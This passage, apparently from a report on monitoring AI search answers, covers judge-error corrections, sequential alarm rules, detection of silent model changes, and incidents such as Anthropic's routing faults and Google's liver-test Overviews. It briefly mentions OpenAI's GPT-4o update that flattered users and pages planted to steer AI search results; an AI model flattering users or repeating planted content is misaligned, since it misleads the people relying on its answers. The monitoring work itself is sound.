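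An older correction uses the judge's error rates. If the judge flags a share p of all answers, q of the wrong ones and f of the right ones, the true share of wrong answers is (p − f)/(q − f). Chen and colleagues prove that the basic prediction-powered estimate is more precise than this one in large samples, but the older formula is useful when an operator has published a judge's error rates and no corrected figure, as Target has. In the labelled test, MOSS's 40 false flags and 32 misses nearly cancelled out, so it flagged 20.3% of pairs when 18.4% were poor. In one run on the live site, it flagged 28.4% of 1,773 pairs. If its error rates were the same there, the true share was (0.284 − 0.117)/(0.584 − 0.117), or about 36%. This is a rough estimate because the mix of products was different on the live site, but it shows that errors that cancel out in a test may not cancel out later.

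If an AI search operator has people read only flagged answers, they will find false flags but not the errors the judge missed, so the operator can't estimate the error rate from their reviews. Target's reviewers confirmed 94 of 113 low-scoring offers as bad matches. This is evidence that the flags were useful, but nobody looked for bad offers that the judge had passed.

This correction does not work for rare harms. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 will usually contain no harmful answers. The human labels could then correct for false flags, but they would not help estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses.

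### Why repeated tests mislead

A monitor produces a new estimate every day, and each estimate can cause a false alarm. Suppose an operator tests each day's answers against the normal error rate, with a threshold that a healthy service crosses on 5% of days. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

Combining all the data since launch makes the tests overlap, so they are no longer independent, but the problem remains. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated sequences of up to 1,000 yes-or-no results with a known average and calculated a standard lower bound on that average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they kept checking as results arrived,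 the share of sequences in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

The operator could divide the 5% equally among the tests, so that each of 30 tests has a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, but this requires knowing the number of tests in advance. If monitoring has no end date, the shares have to shrink so that their sum never exceeds 5%. One scheme gives day i a share of (6/π²) × 5%/i², which is 3% on the first day and 0.003% on the thirtieth. A fault that began on the thirtieth day would have to be very large to trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such schemes waste evidence because they ignore how much the tests overlap.

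A better solution is a bound that is valid at all times, meaning that the chance of it ever being wrong is limited. Such a bound can be built from imaginary bets. In a fair game, a player who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. A monitor can start with an imaginary $1 and bet that wrong answers are more common than, say, 10%. If the true rate is 10% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the balance will probably never reach $20. If it does, the operator can conclude that the rate is above 10%, with at most a 5% risk of error, whenever that happens. Repeating this for every possible rate gives a lower bound, the smallest rate that the bets have not yet ruled out.

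### An alarm rule for continuous use

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to detect a harmful rise in errors. Let R₀ be the error rate during an initial period when the service works acceptably, and let Rₛ be the rate on day s after monitoring begins. The running average up to day t is

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t

The operator chooses a tolerance ε, such as 3 percentage points, for rises too small to matter. None of the true rates are known, so the rule uses an upper bound U₀ on the initial rate and a lower bound Lₜ on the running average. It raises an alarm on the first day when

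Lₜ > U₀ + ε

If the running average never exceeds R₀ + ε, the chance that the rule ever raises an alarm is at most δ₀ + δ₁. δ₀ is the chance that U₀ is below the true initial rate, and δ₁ is the chance that Lₜ is ever above the true running average. If both bounds are correct, then Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U₀ + ε, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong.

A simple upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

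U₀ = R̂₀ + √[ ln(1/δ₀)/(2n₀) ]

where R̂₀ is the measured initial rate and n₀ is the number of answers behind it. If people find errors in 10% of 1,000 initial answers and δ₀ is 5%, U₀ is 13.9%. With a tolerance of 3 points, the lower bound has to exceed 16.9% before the alarm sounds. A lasting rise from 10% to 15% would then almost certainly go undetected, although it is larger than the tolerance. With 10,000 initial answers, the limit would be 14.2%, and the rule could detect that rise. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the data are tighter. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 initial examples gave a margin of about 2.5 points instead of 3.9.

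The lower bound is the measured running average minus a margin, u(Vₜ)/t. Vₜ is the sum of the squared differences between each day's measured rate and the average of the days before it, so the margin is larger when the results are erratic. u(Vₜ) grows more slowly than t, so the margin shrinks as data accumulates. This version allows the true rate to change from day to day. The betting version described above can be tighter early on, but it assumes a constant rate.

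The rule responds to errors but does not respond to harmless changes, unlike methods that detect change without graded answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Of the several ways they distorted the images, only moving the digits within the image consistently caused a significant loss of accuracy, although it looks the least serious to a person. They also describe a version with an absolute limit, such as an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%. This version can detect an error rate that has been too high since launch.

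### Adding a judge to the alarm rule

The original rule requires correct labels for a continuing stream of answers, which is expensive if people have to read each one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add the judge's grades through the same correction as above. At each step s, the estimated error rate is

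R̂ₛ = Hₛ + ηₛ(Jₛ − J′ₛ)

Hₛ is the error rate among the few answers with correct labels. J′ₛ is the error rate for the same answers according to the judge, and Jₛ is the rate according to the judge for a larger unlabelled batch. The weight ηₛ has the same role as λ. The rule averages the estimates made since monitoring began and compares the lower bound with the limit, as before.

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any judge, however inaccurate. The method must set the weight from earlier data only, because choosing it after seeing the current batch could bias the estimate. A poor judge can still delay a true alarm. Subtracting one rate from another allows estimates below 0 or above 1, and with a weight of 1 their range can be three times as wide as the original 0 to 1. The bounds must allow for this wider range, so the judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to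 compensate.

In their main test with language models, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, as it answered questions from five standard question sets. At each step, the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 without. A second language model, the judge, also answered all 16, and the monitor used its answers as a provisional answer key. From step 200, the researchers switched to harder questions that another, larger model had got wrong. The true running average error rate exceeded the allowed limit at step 280. The method with the judge raised an alarm at about step 500, and the version that used only the known answers raised one at about step 530.

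The judge therefore saved about 30 of the 250 steps between crossing the limit and the alarm. A better judge saved more steps. With adaptive weights, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest judge and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Adaptive weights also reduced the harm from an inaccurate judge. In a test on images with such a judge, a fixed weight could make detection slower than using correct labels alone, while adaptive weights did about as well as correct labels alone.

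Each step in this test used one correct label. If an AI search operator had people grade 20 answers a day, the 300 steps from the start of the harder questions to the alarm would take 15 days. OpenAI recognised the flattery in its GPT-4o update after about three days. The test used the paper's default settings, which allow a fairly high 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit would mean a longer wait. However, the shift in the test was artificial, and a larger fault would trigger the alarm sooner. The questions came with answer keys, so the test did not include the human grading errors that Thakur and colleagues found.

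### Sudden faults and long averages

Some of the delay comes from the running average itself. In the test with language models, the harder questions began at step 200, but the true average did not exceed the limit until step 280. Even with exact error rates, a monitor would have had a delay of 80 steps. The other 220 steps of delay came from uncertainty about the rates.

This delay grows with the age of the service. Suppose the error rate has been at its initial level for s days and then rises by Δ, with a tolerance of ε. After d more days, the running average has risen by Δd/(s + d), which exceeds the tolerance only when

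d > sε/(Δ − ε)

If the rate jumps from 10% to 20% after ten days and the tolerance is 3 points, the average exceeds the limit on the fifth day of the fault. If the same jump happens after 200 days, the average doesn't exceed the limit until the 86th day. On the invented service, with a million answers a day, users would receive about 8.6 million extra wrong answers in those 86 days. The rule would still be working as designed, since Zhang and colleagues aim to detect lasting decline and distinguish their method from others that test the current error rate.

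The operator could restart the average every 30 days. A fault that began after 200 days would then come 20 days into a period, and the average would exceed the limit after nine days instead of 86. However, each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm. If the risk is 5% in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 periods could be as high as 46%.

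Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more thorough version, which starts a new test every day, keeps the earlier ones running and raises an alarm as soon as any of them does. The test that began on the day of the fault includes no earlier good days that would lower its measured error rate. Because the monitor keeps starting tests, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator can control only the average wait for one. That wait is at least 1/δ days if each test has a false-alarm risk of δ. A risk of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 days. Guaranteeing an average of a year requires a risk of about 0.27% per test, which makes each test slower to detect a real fault.

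*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a related approach, with bounds computed backwards from the newest results. It shows that the larger the rise in errors, the shorter the expected delay before an alarm. Any alarm rule that depends on human grades still needs graded answers from after the fault began, so if grading takes a week, the alarm will come at least a week after the fault.

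## Detecting change without judging answers

An operator can get earlier warnings from signals that need no grading, such as the number of failed requests or the age of the retrieved pages. These signals take little computation and can cover all traffic. They show only that something has changed, so someone still has to check whether the answers got worse.

### Service health

The most basic signal is whether the service responds. *GOV.UK Site search alerts and monitoring* describes the alert rules for search on the British government's website, which returns ranked links, not written answers. The team aims for about 99.99% of searches to succeed over any 24 hours. Three alerts use rolling success rates, calculated over the most recent five minutes, hour or day.

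| Window | Alert if the success rate stays below | For more than | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 10 minutes | Critical |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 2 hours | Critical |
| 24 hours | 99.99% | 24 hours | Warning |

The three windows detect different faults. Suppose traffic is steady and one search in 200 starts to fail. The five-minute rate settles at 99.5%, so the first alert never sounds. The hourly rate drops below 99.9% after 12 minutes, and the second alert sounds two hours later. A complete five-minute outage is just too short to trigger either critical alert, but it keeps the daily rate below 99.99% for slightly more than 24 hours, so staff get a warning the next day.

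These alerts count a search as successful if the software returns a result without an error. An AI search system could recommend ten times the proper dose of weedkiller in every answer about lawns without triggering any of the three. GOV.UK has separate quality alerts that use sample queries. One of them tracks recall, the share of known good pages that appear in the top three results. It warns staff when recall falls below 90% and becomes critical below 80%.

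A success rate can also stay perfect while a feature is broken. GOV.UK's autocomplete suggests searches as people type. If Google's underlying service returns a common error, GOV.UK's software returns an empty list instead, and the request counts as a success. Staff therefore count the suggestions and get an alert when an hour of requests produces none. They can't treat every empty list as a fault, because about half of requests produce no suggestions even when the service is working properly.

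AI search has the same weakness if it falls back on links whenever the model fails to respond, because every request would succeed even if the model stopped writing answers.

### Answers, questions and pages

Monitoring the share of questions that receive a generated answer would reveal that failure within minutes. It would also reveal an accidental change to the confidence threshold, but it wouldn't show whether a change was an improvement. For example, when Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries in 2024, fewer of those queries should have produced an AI Overview, so a resulting drop in the share would have been a good sign.

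The share of queries that show Overviews also depends on what people ask. Grossman and colleagues saw Overviews for 51.5% of representative queries but only 8.1% of trending ones. If those rates held while trending queries rose from 10% to 30% of traffic, the overall share would fall from 47% to 38%, even though the system treated each kind of query as before. Tracking the share separately for each kind of query avoids mistaking this shift in traffic for a change in the system.

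The mix of questions is itself a useful signal. Software can sort questions by topic, language or length and compare each category's share of traffic with its share in an earlier period. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If health questions rise from 10% to 20% of traffic, shopping questions fall from 40% to 30% and nothing else changes, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no categories in common.

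An operator can calculate this measure every hour, but a fair comparison for a Monday morning is with earlier Monday mornings. A jump might mean that a new group of users has arrived or that a topic is in the news. The measure misses changes within a category, such as parents starting to ask about doses for toddlers instead of older children. It also can't detect faults in the system itself, which can start giving wrong answers even when the questions are the same as last week's.

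The age of retrieved pages can reveal that an index has stopped updating, but how soon depends on the measure. If the median page is normally 200 days old, a frozen index would raise the median by only about one day each day, which could go unnoticed for weeks. The share of pages less than a day old would fall to zero within a day. The operator should also record when the system copied each page. An old page is harmless if the copy is recent, but a copy made before a page was corrected may still contain the wrong dose.

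To track where pages come from, an operator can count how many are from websites that the system had not used in the past month. Many planted pages would raise that number quickly. A single planted page, like Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking, would not noticeably change the service-wide total, so the operator has to count pages by topic. This method also doesn't detect false text that someone adds to a familiar website.

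The origin of a cited source is a weak guide to an answer's accuracy. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that accurate Overviews in Oumi's tests cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7% of the time. Nor does a good source guarantee a correct answer. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

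### User complaints

Complaints from people who have read the answers can reveal faults that no one thought to measure, but only if those people notice the error. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. He could tell something was wrong because a newspaper headline about the death appeared directly below the answer.

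Most errors have no such contradiction beside them, and confident wording discourages people from looking for one. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) describes an experiment that showed people trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply. Nearly 90% of participants trusted those words when they expressed certainty, while about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when the words expressed doubt. An update that made answers sound more certain could therefore reduce complaints without reducing errors.

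A rise in complaints can also take time to stand out from the usual level. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded the replies of Claude, the company's general assistant. The same faults could affect a model that writes search answers.

The first fault began on August 5, 2025, when software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, and the other could make the software discard the most probable next token. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first fault worse. Complaints spiked that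 day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on August 31, the first fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

By late August, complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. It deployed a fix for the first fault on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. After Anthropic had reversed the change that caused the third fault in one model, users' reports also pointed to a second affected model, Opus 3. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Opus 3 on September 12.

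An invented example shows why the early complaints were hard to interpret. Suppose users complain about 0.5% of normal replies and 2% of faulty ones. With a million replies a day, a fault that affects 0.8% of them raises complaints from 5,000 to 5,120, an increase that could easily be chance. A fault that affects 16% raises them to 7,400.

Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random decline. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added tests for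 unexpected characters to its deployment process. A simple count of such characters in live traffic could have revealed the second fault without a judge.

### Detecting a silent change of model

An operator that rents its model from a supplier may not know when the supplier changes it. The operator could send the model the same question every hour, but the wording of the replies would vary even if the model stayed the same. Log-probability tracking solves this problem by comparing the probabilities behind the output. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, present it as a method for anyone who uses a model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to it. The test has four steps:

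1. Send the letter "x" to the model ten times, ask for one token of output each time, and store the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest tokens. Providers that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Collect ten more responses later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set, and find the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, S.
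4. Pool the 20 responses, split them at random into two sets of ten many times, and recalculate S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.20, −2.00 and −3.00 in the first set and −0.25, −1.90 and −3.00 in the second. S is then (0.05 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.05. If only four of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.05, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The fourth step is necessary because log probabilities vary between identical requests, depending on the hardware and the other requests being processed at the same time.

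To measure how small a change the test could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are trained for another 1 to 512 steps, with a single conversation per step. Others have some of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) removed, have random noise added to their weights, or are trained further with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models and compared three methods by AUROC, which here is the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one.

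| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall. But it costs far less and is much more sensitive to small changes. It could detect a single step of ordinary training, and it could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024. The algebra test needed about one weight in 16 to be removed, and Model Equality Testing needed one in two. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA training. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

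The costs are for one round of sampling an hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For log-probability tracking, a round is a single request, so $0.14 a year pays for a new set of ten responses every ten hours.

The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months. Hourly tests would produce many false alarms at an ordinary threshold, so they required S to be above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. No provider confirmed any of these. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

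Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also obstruct the test. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens.

### Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

A later method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), needs only the output text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. They send these prompts with the temperature, which controls how random the output is, at its lowest setting.

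If two tokens have scores that differ by d, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring one at temperature T is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and a small update puts one ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the difference would take hundreds of thousands of replies. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, so a few replies could reveal the change. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal a small update at that temperature, because if one token already leads by 1, the model will choose it practically every time, both before and after the update.

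Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations between identical requests make border inputs fairly common. The method finds them by sending each short prompt three times and keeping those that produce more than one output. The researchers found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and further effort raised the share to 78%.

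The method first collects 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and every later check collects three more replies to each. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues averaged the total variation distance between old and new replies over the five inputs. The simplest rule would raise an alarm whenever a token appeared in only one of the two sets of replies, but with three new replies it would be far too sensitive. If two tokens were exactly tied on each input, all three replies to an input would agree 25% of the time, so at least one of the five inputs would cause a false alarm in 76% of checks.

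On TinyChange, this time with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, even at its best temperature, reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 for $67. When the change was a single step of training, B3IT's AUROC was 0.87. One check therefore leaves considerable doubt about a change this small, and an operator would want to confirm the result with another check.

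In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. This rule avoids counting brief fluctuations but delays detection. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that on January 29 the company had redirected users of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

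Both methods can miss intermittent faults. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a day of hourly probes would have had only about an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server. Neither method identifies the cause of a change or shows whether answers got worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, a difference the researchers think was superficial. They recommend using the alerts to decide when to run a more thorough evaluation.

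### When the web changes too

Both methods test the model on its own, but an AI search answer also depends on instructions and retrieved pages. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. A probe that bypasses the product's instructions would miss such a change. A probe that goes through the whole search system can raise false alarms, because a new page can change the answer even if the model and instructions are the same. Border inputs would be especially unreliable in this kind of probe, since almost any difference in the retrieved text could break the tie.

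An operator can separate these causes with two kinds of probe. The first gives the current model a stored question and the passages originally retrieved for it. If the answers change by more than their usual variation, the model, its settings or its instructions must have changed. The second runs stored search queries against the current index and compares the pages returned with the earlier ones. The operator has to store the queries as well as the questions, because a new model may rewrite a question differently and so retrieve different pages even if the web hasn't changed. If the live system now gives 100 millilitres as the weedkiller dose but the model still gives 10 when it receives last month's passages, the operator should check the pages first.

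A related approach uses current pages but compares the model with a program that does not change. In *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures*, Gupta, Haque and colleagues (2025) give the same live news articles to a language model and a rule-based program, and each extracts facts about people, places and organisations. A large change in the gap between the two outputs triggers an alert. The rules can also fail, for example when the news fills up with names missing from the program's dictionaries, and the gap may then widen even though the model is working as before.

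People outside the company usually can't run these controlled tests on a search product. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that such products typically have no controlled interface for researchers, so probing the ordinary user interface is the only option. Outsiders can ask the same questions months apart and grade the answers, but they can't tell whether a difference came from a change in the model or in the web.

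### When accuracy improves and support declines

For the New York Times, Oumi ran the same 4,326 searches in October 2025 and February 2026, before and after Google upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. With so many searches, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Support from the cited pages worsened over the same period. The article in The Star calls an answer "ungrounded" if the linked websites do not completely support the information in it. It gives the share of ungrounded answers as a percentage of correct answers, not of all searches, but combining that share with the accuracy figures gives a rough estimate for all Overviews:

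| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, of all Overviews | about 54% | about 40% |

The estimate for February is close to Oumi's own figure of 39%. Although accuracy improved, the share of Overviews that were both right and fully checkable fell about 14 points. An operator that cares about both accuracy and checkability needs a separate alarm for each, because an average of the two scores could hide a decline in one.

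Google complained to Ortiz that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, and repeated its objections to SimpleQA's stored answers and unrealistic questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA was designed for models without internet access and contains only questions that at least one model had failed, which makes errors more likely.

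Oumi replies that Google prefers its own corrected version of the question set, which has about a quarter as many questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. Oumi also checked its judges by hand, but only on a small sample. It has a commercial interest in the result because it built the model that judged support, a newer version of HallOumi. The earlier version wrongly flagged 24% of supported statements in Agnoli and colleagues' health audit.

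These objections are stronger against the levels than against the changes. A wrong stored answer or a strict judge would affect both rounds, so it could make the 91% or 56% figure inaccurate without causing the whole difference between October and February. The mismatch with real searches is more serious, since support could have changed differently for the questions people actually ask. Oumi also measured support only where every citation pointed to specific text that Oumi could find on the page.

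Longer answers could also explain part of the decline, because a single unsupported claim makes an Overview ungrounded. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, 63% of answers with nine claims would be fully supported, but only 44% of answers with 16 claims. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims in Gemini 3's Overviews. Comparing that with the October figure would show whether the claims themselves had become less reliable.

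## Limiting harm after an alarm

An alarm protects nobody until the operator acts on it. The number of faulty answers that users receive before the operator stops a fault is

exposure = answers per hour × share affected × (hours to detect + hours to act)

The hypothetical service gives a million answers a day. If a fault affects 2% of them, users receive about 833 faulty answers an hour. Suppose the operator takes 6 hours to detect the fault and another 48 to agree on a response and carry it out. Users would receive 45,000 faulty answers in that time, compared with 5,000 if the operator stopped the fault as soon as it was detected. Halving the detection time would prevent 2,500 faulty answers, while halving the response time would prevent 20,000.

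The formula assumes that the share of answers affected stays constant. If a fault grows, as Anthropic's routing error did, the operator has to calculate each period separately and add the results. The formula also doesn't measure how much harm the affected answers cause, and 5,000 wrong doses may be worse than 45,000 wrong film dates.

### Responses from narrow to wide

The table lists seven responses, starting with the one that affects the fewest answers. The times are rough estimates, except for the GPT-4o rollback.

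| Response | Fault it suits | Time to take effect | Useful service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite or withhold one answer | An isolated error that an inline check can find | Seconds | That answer, if the flag was wrong |
| Add a warning | An answer that is useful but incomplete or uncertain | Seconds, once a rule exists | Very little |
| Fall back to links | Errors the model makes when writing from good pages | Seconds | The summary |
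| Bar a class of questions | Repeated harmful answers on one topic | Minutes to hours | Every good answer on that topic |
| Exclude a source | A planted or outdated page | Hours to days, if copies are in storage | Accurate pages from the same site |
| Restore the previous version | A fault that arrived with an update | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | The update's improvements |
| Switch the feature off | A severe fault of unknown cause | Minutes after the decision | Every generated answer |

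Wider responses usually require less knowledge of the fault. Software that rewrites an answer has to identify the wrong claim and find the right one, whereas staff can switch the feature off knowing only that something is seriously wrong. An operator can also use a fast, partial response while preparing a slower one. OpenAI did this with the flattering GPT-4o update, changing the model's instructions before restoring the previous version.

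Widening a block can withhold many more useful answers while preventing few additional harmful ones. Suppose again that 50,000 of the invented service's million daily questions concern medicines, chemicals or emergencies, and that they account for 900 of its 1,000 harmful answers. Blocking answers to all of these questions would withhold 49,100 harmless answers, about 55 for each harmful one. Switching off the whole feature would stop the other 100 harmful answers too, but it would withhold another 949,900 harmless ones, about 9,500 for each additional harmful answer stopped. Blocking the three topics may be worthwhile, since a user who gets links instead of a good summary loses only some time. Switching off the whole feature is hard to justify unless the remaining harms are very severe.

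Showing a warning disrupts the service least, but it works only if people see it and act on it. Google says its AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory reports in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no such warning appears when users first see the medical advice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes the notice as small print at the end of the Overview. It also reports that most people in an April 2025 survey of more than 1,600 American adults considered these answers reliable.

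Labels can also disappear. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that some Overviews on desktop no longer had the label identifying them as AI Overviews, although the mobile version still did. An operator that relies on a label or warning therefore has to monitor whether it appears.

### Whether links are a safe fallback

Falling back to links resembles an older idea from control engineering. Engineers pair a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simpler, less capable one that they can check thoroughly. A monitor switches to the simple controller if the system approaches an unsafe state. The Simplex architecture is one version of this design. Mirto and colleagues treat runtime assurance, the field that studies such designs, as one of five partly disconnected bodies of research relevant to AI systems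 that act in several steps.

After an alarm, a drone might switch from its experimental flight software to a basic program that only keeps it level and lands it. This works if the basic program is safe in the situation where it takes over, the monitor acts while the drone still has enough height to recover, and the original fault does not also affect the basic program.

A list of links only partly meets these conditions. It is a reasonable fallback when the fault is in the model's writing, but a poor one when the fault is in retrieval. It removes errors that the model introduces when it writes, such as changing a dose from 10 millilitres to 100. But if a planted page has reached the top of the results, the list sends the user straight to it, and a frozen index affects the list as well as the answer. For malicious links, traditional search may even be worse, since Luo and colleagues found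 the AI services they tested safer than traditional search engines.

After a search engine withdraws a generated answer, the results page may show a short excerpt above the links, and an excerpt can take a number out of context just as a generated summary can. The page may also invite the user to ask another AI feature the same question. Both happened after Google withdrew its answers about liver tests.

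### The liver-test answers

British doctors often use blood tests called liver function tests to diagnose and monitor liver disease. Patients may receive the numbers without an explanation and search for the normal range. In early 2025, the British Liver Trust (2026), a patients' charity, noticed that the AI Overview for "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" was misleading.

The Overview listed numerical ranges with little context. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* reports the charity's complaint that putting the numbers in bold made it easy for readers to miss that the ranges might not apply to them. The Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a May 2025 report by British health organisations, states that the first summary was accurate only for adult men, although normal values vary with sex, age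 and ethnicity. Three of the references came from the United States and one from India, where standards differ from Britain's. The report warned that the ranges could differ from British normal ranges by up to a factor of 10.

Even a correct range could have misled patients. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, and many have no symptoms until the final stages, so someone who compared their result with the Overview might have skipped a follow-up appointment. Healthy people could also have wrongly concluded that they were ill, because 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver.

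The charities had reported the problem to Google long before the press covered it. They presented their report to the company in July 2025, according to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, or in May, according to The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework*. The Forum then worked with the Guardian on a series about misleading health Overviews, so the newspaper's investigation drew on problems patient groups had already found. The OECD's entry in its database of AI incidents, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, is dated January 2, 2026.

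On January 11, the Guardian reported that Overviews no longer appeared for two of the searches, one about the normal range for liver blood tests and the other using the term "liver function tests". The report came nine days after the OECD's entry, but about six months after the July presentation. Under the exposure formula, nearly all of the delay after July counts as time to act.

Close variants of the two searches, "LFT reference range" and "LFT test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), still triggered Overviews at first, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that further checks several hours after the Guardian's article found no Overview for any of the tested variants. Google still offered to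 answer the same questions in AI Mode. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* attributes these checks to TechCrunch. Google may have widened the ban in the meantime, but whether it shows an Overview can also vary between searches, so a few checks cannot show whether it did.

Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that by the following Tuesday, the original searches showed short excerpts from ordinary results. None of these reports examined whether the excerpts explained the ranges better than the Overviews had.

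Google did not concede that the answers were wrong. It declined to comment on individual removals and said that it makes "broad improvements" when Overviews miss context. Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Google also told Tom's Guide (*'We work to make broad improvements'*) that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete, so the full context of the Overviews was hard to assess.

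Google and the charities are partly applying different standards. An Overview can agree with a good American source and still be unsuitable for a British patient. A support check would pass that answer, so the operator would get no internal alarm. But a range that is right only for adult men is also inaccurate for a woman searching for her own, which Google's general statement does not address. Google's complaint about partial examples is fair for screenshots, since fake ones circulated in 2024, but the charities had supplied the exact wording of the liver query, so Google could have run the search itself.

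An operator that disputes an alarm can still replace the summary for the affected question with links while experts review it. For a question about medical tests, a few days without a summary would harm users much less than several months with a potentially misleading one.

### Barring a phrase or a class of questions

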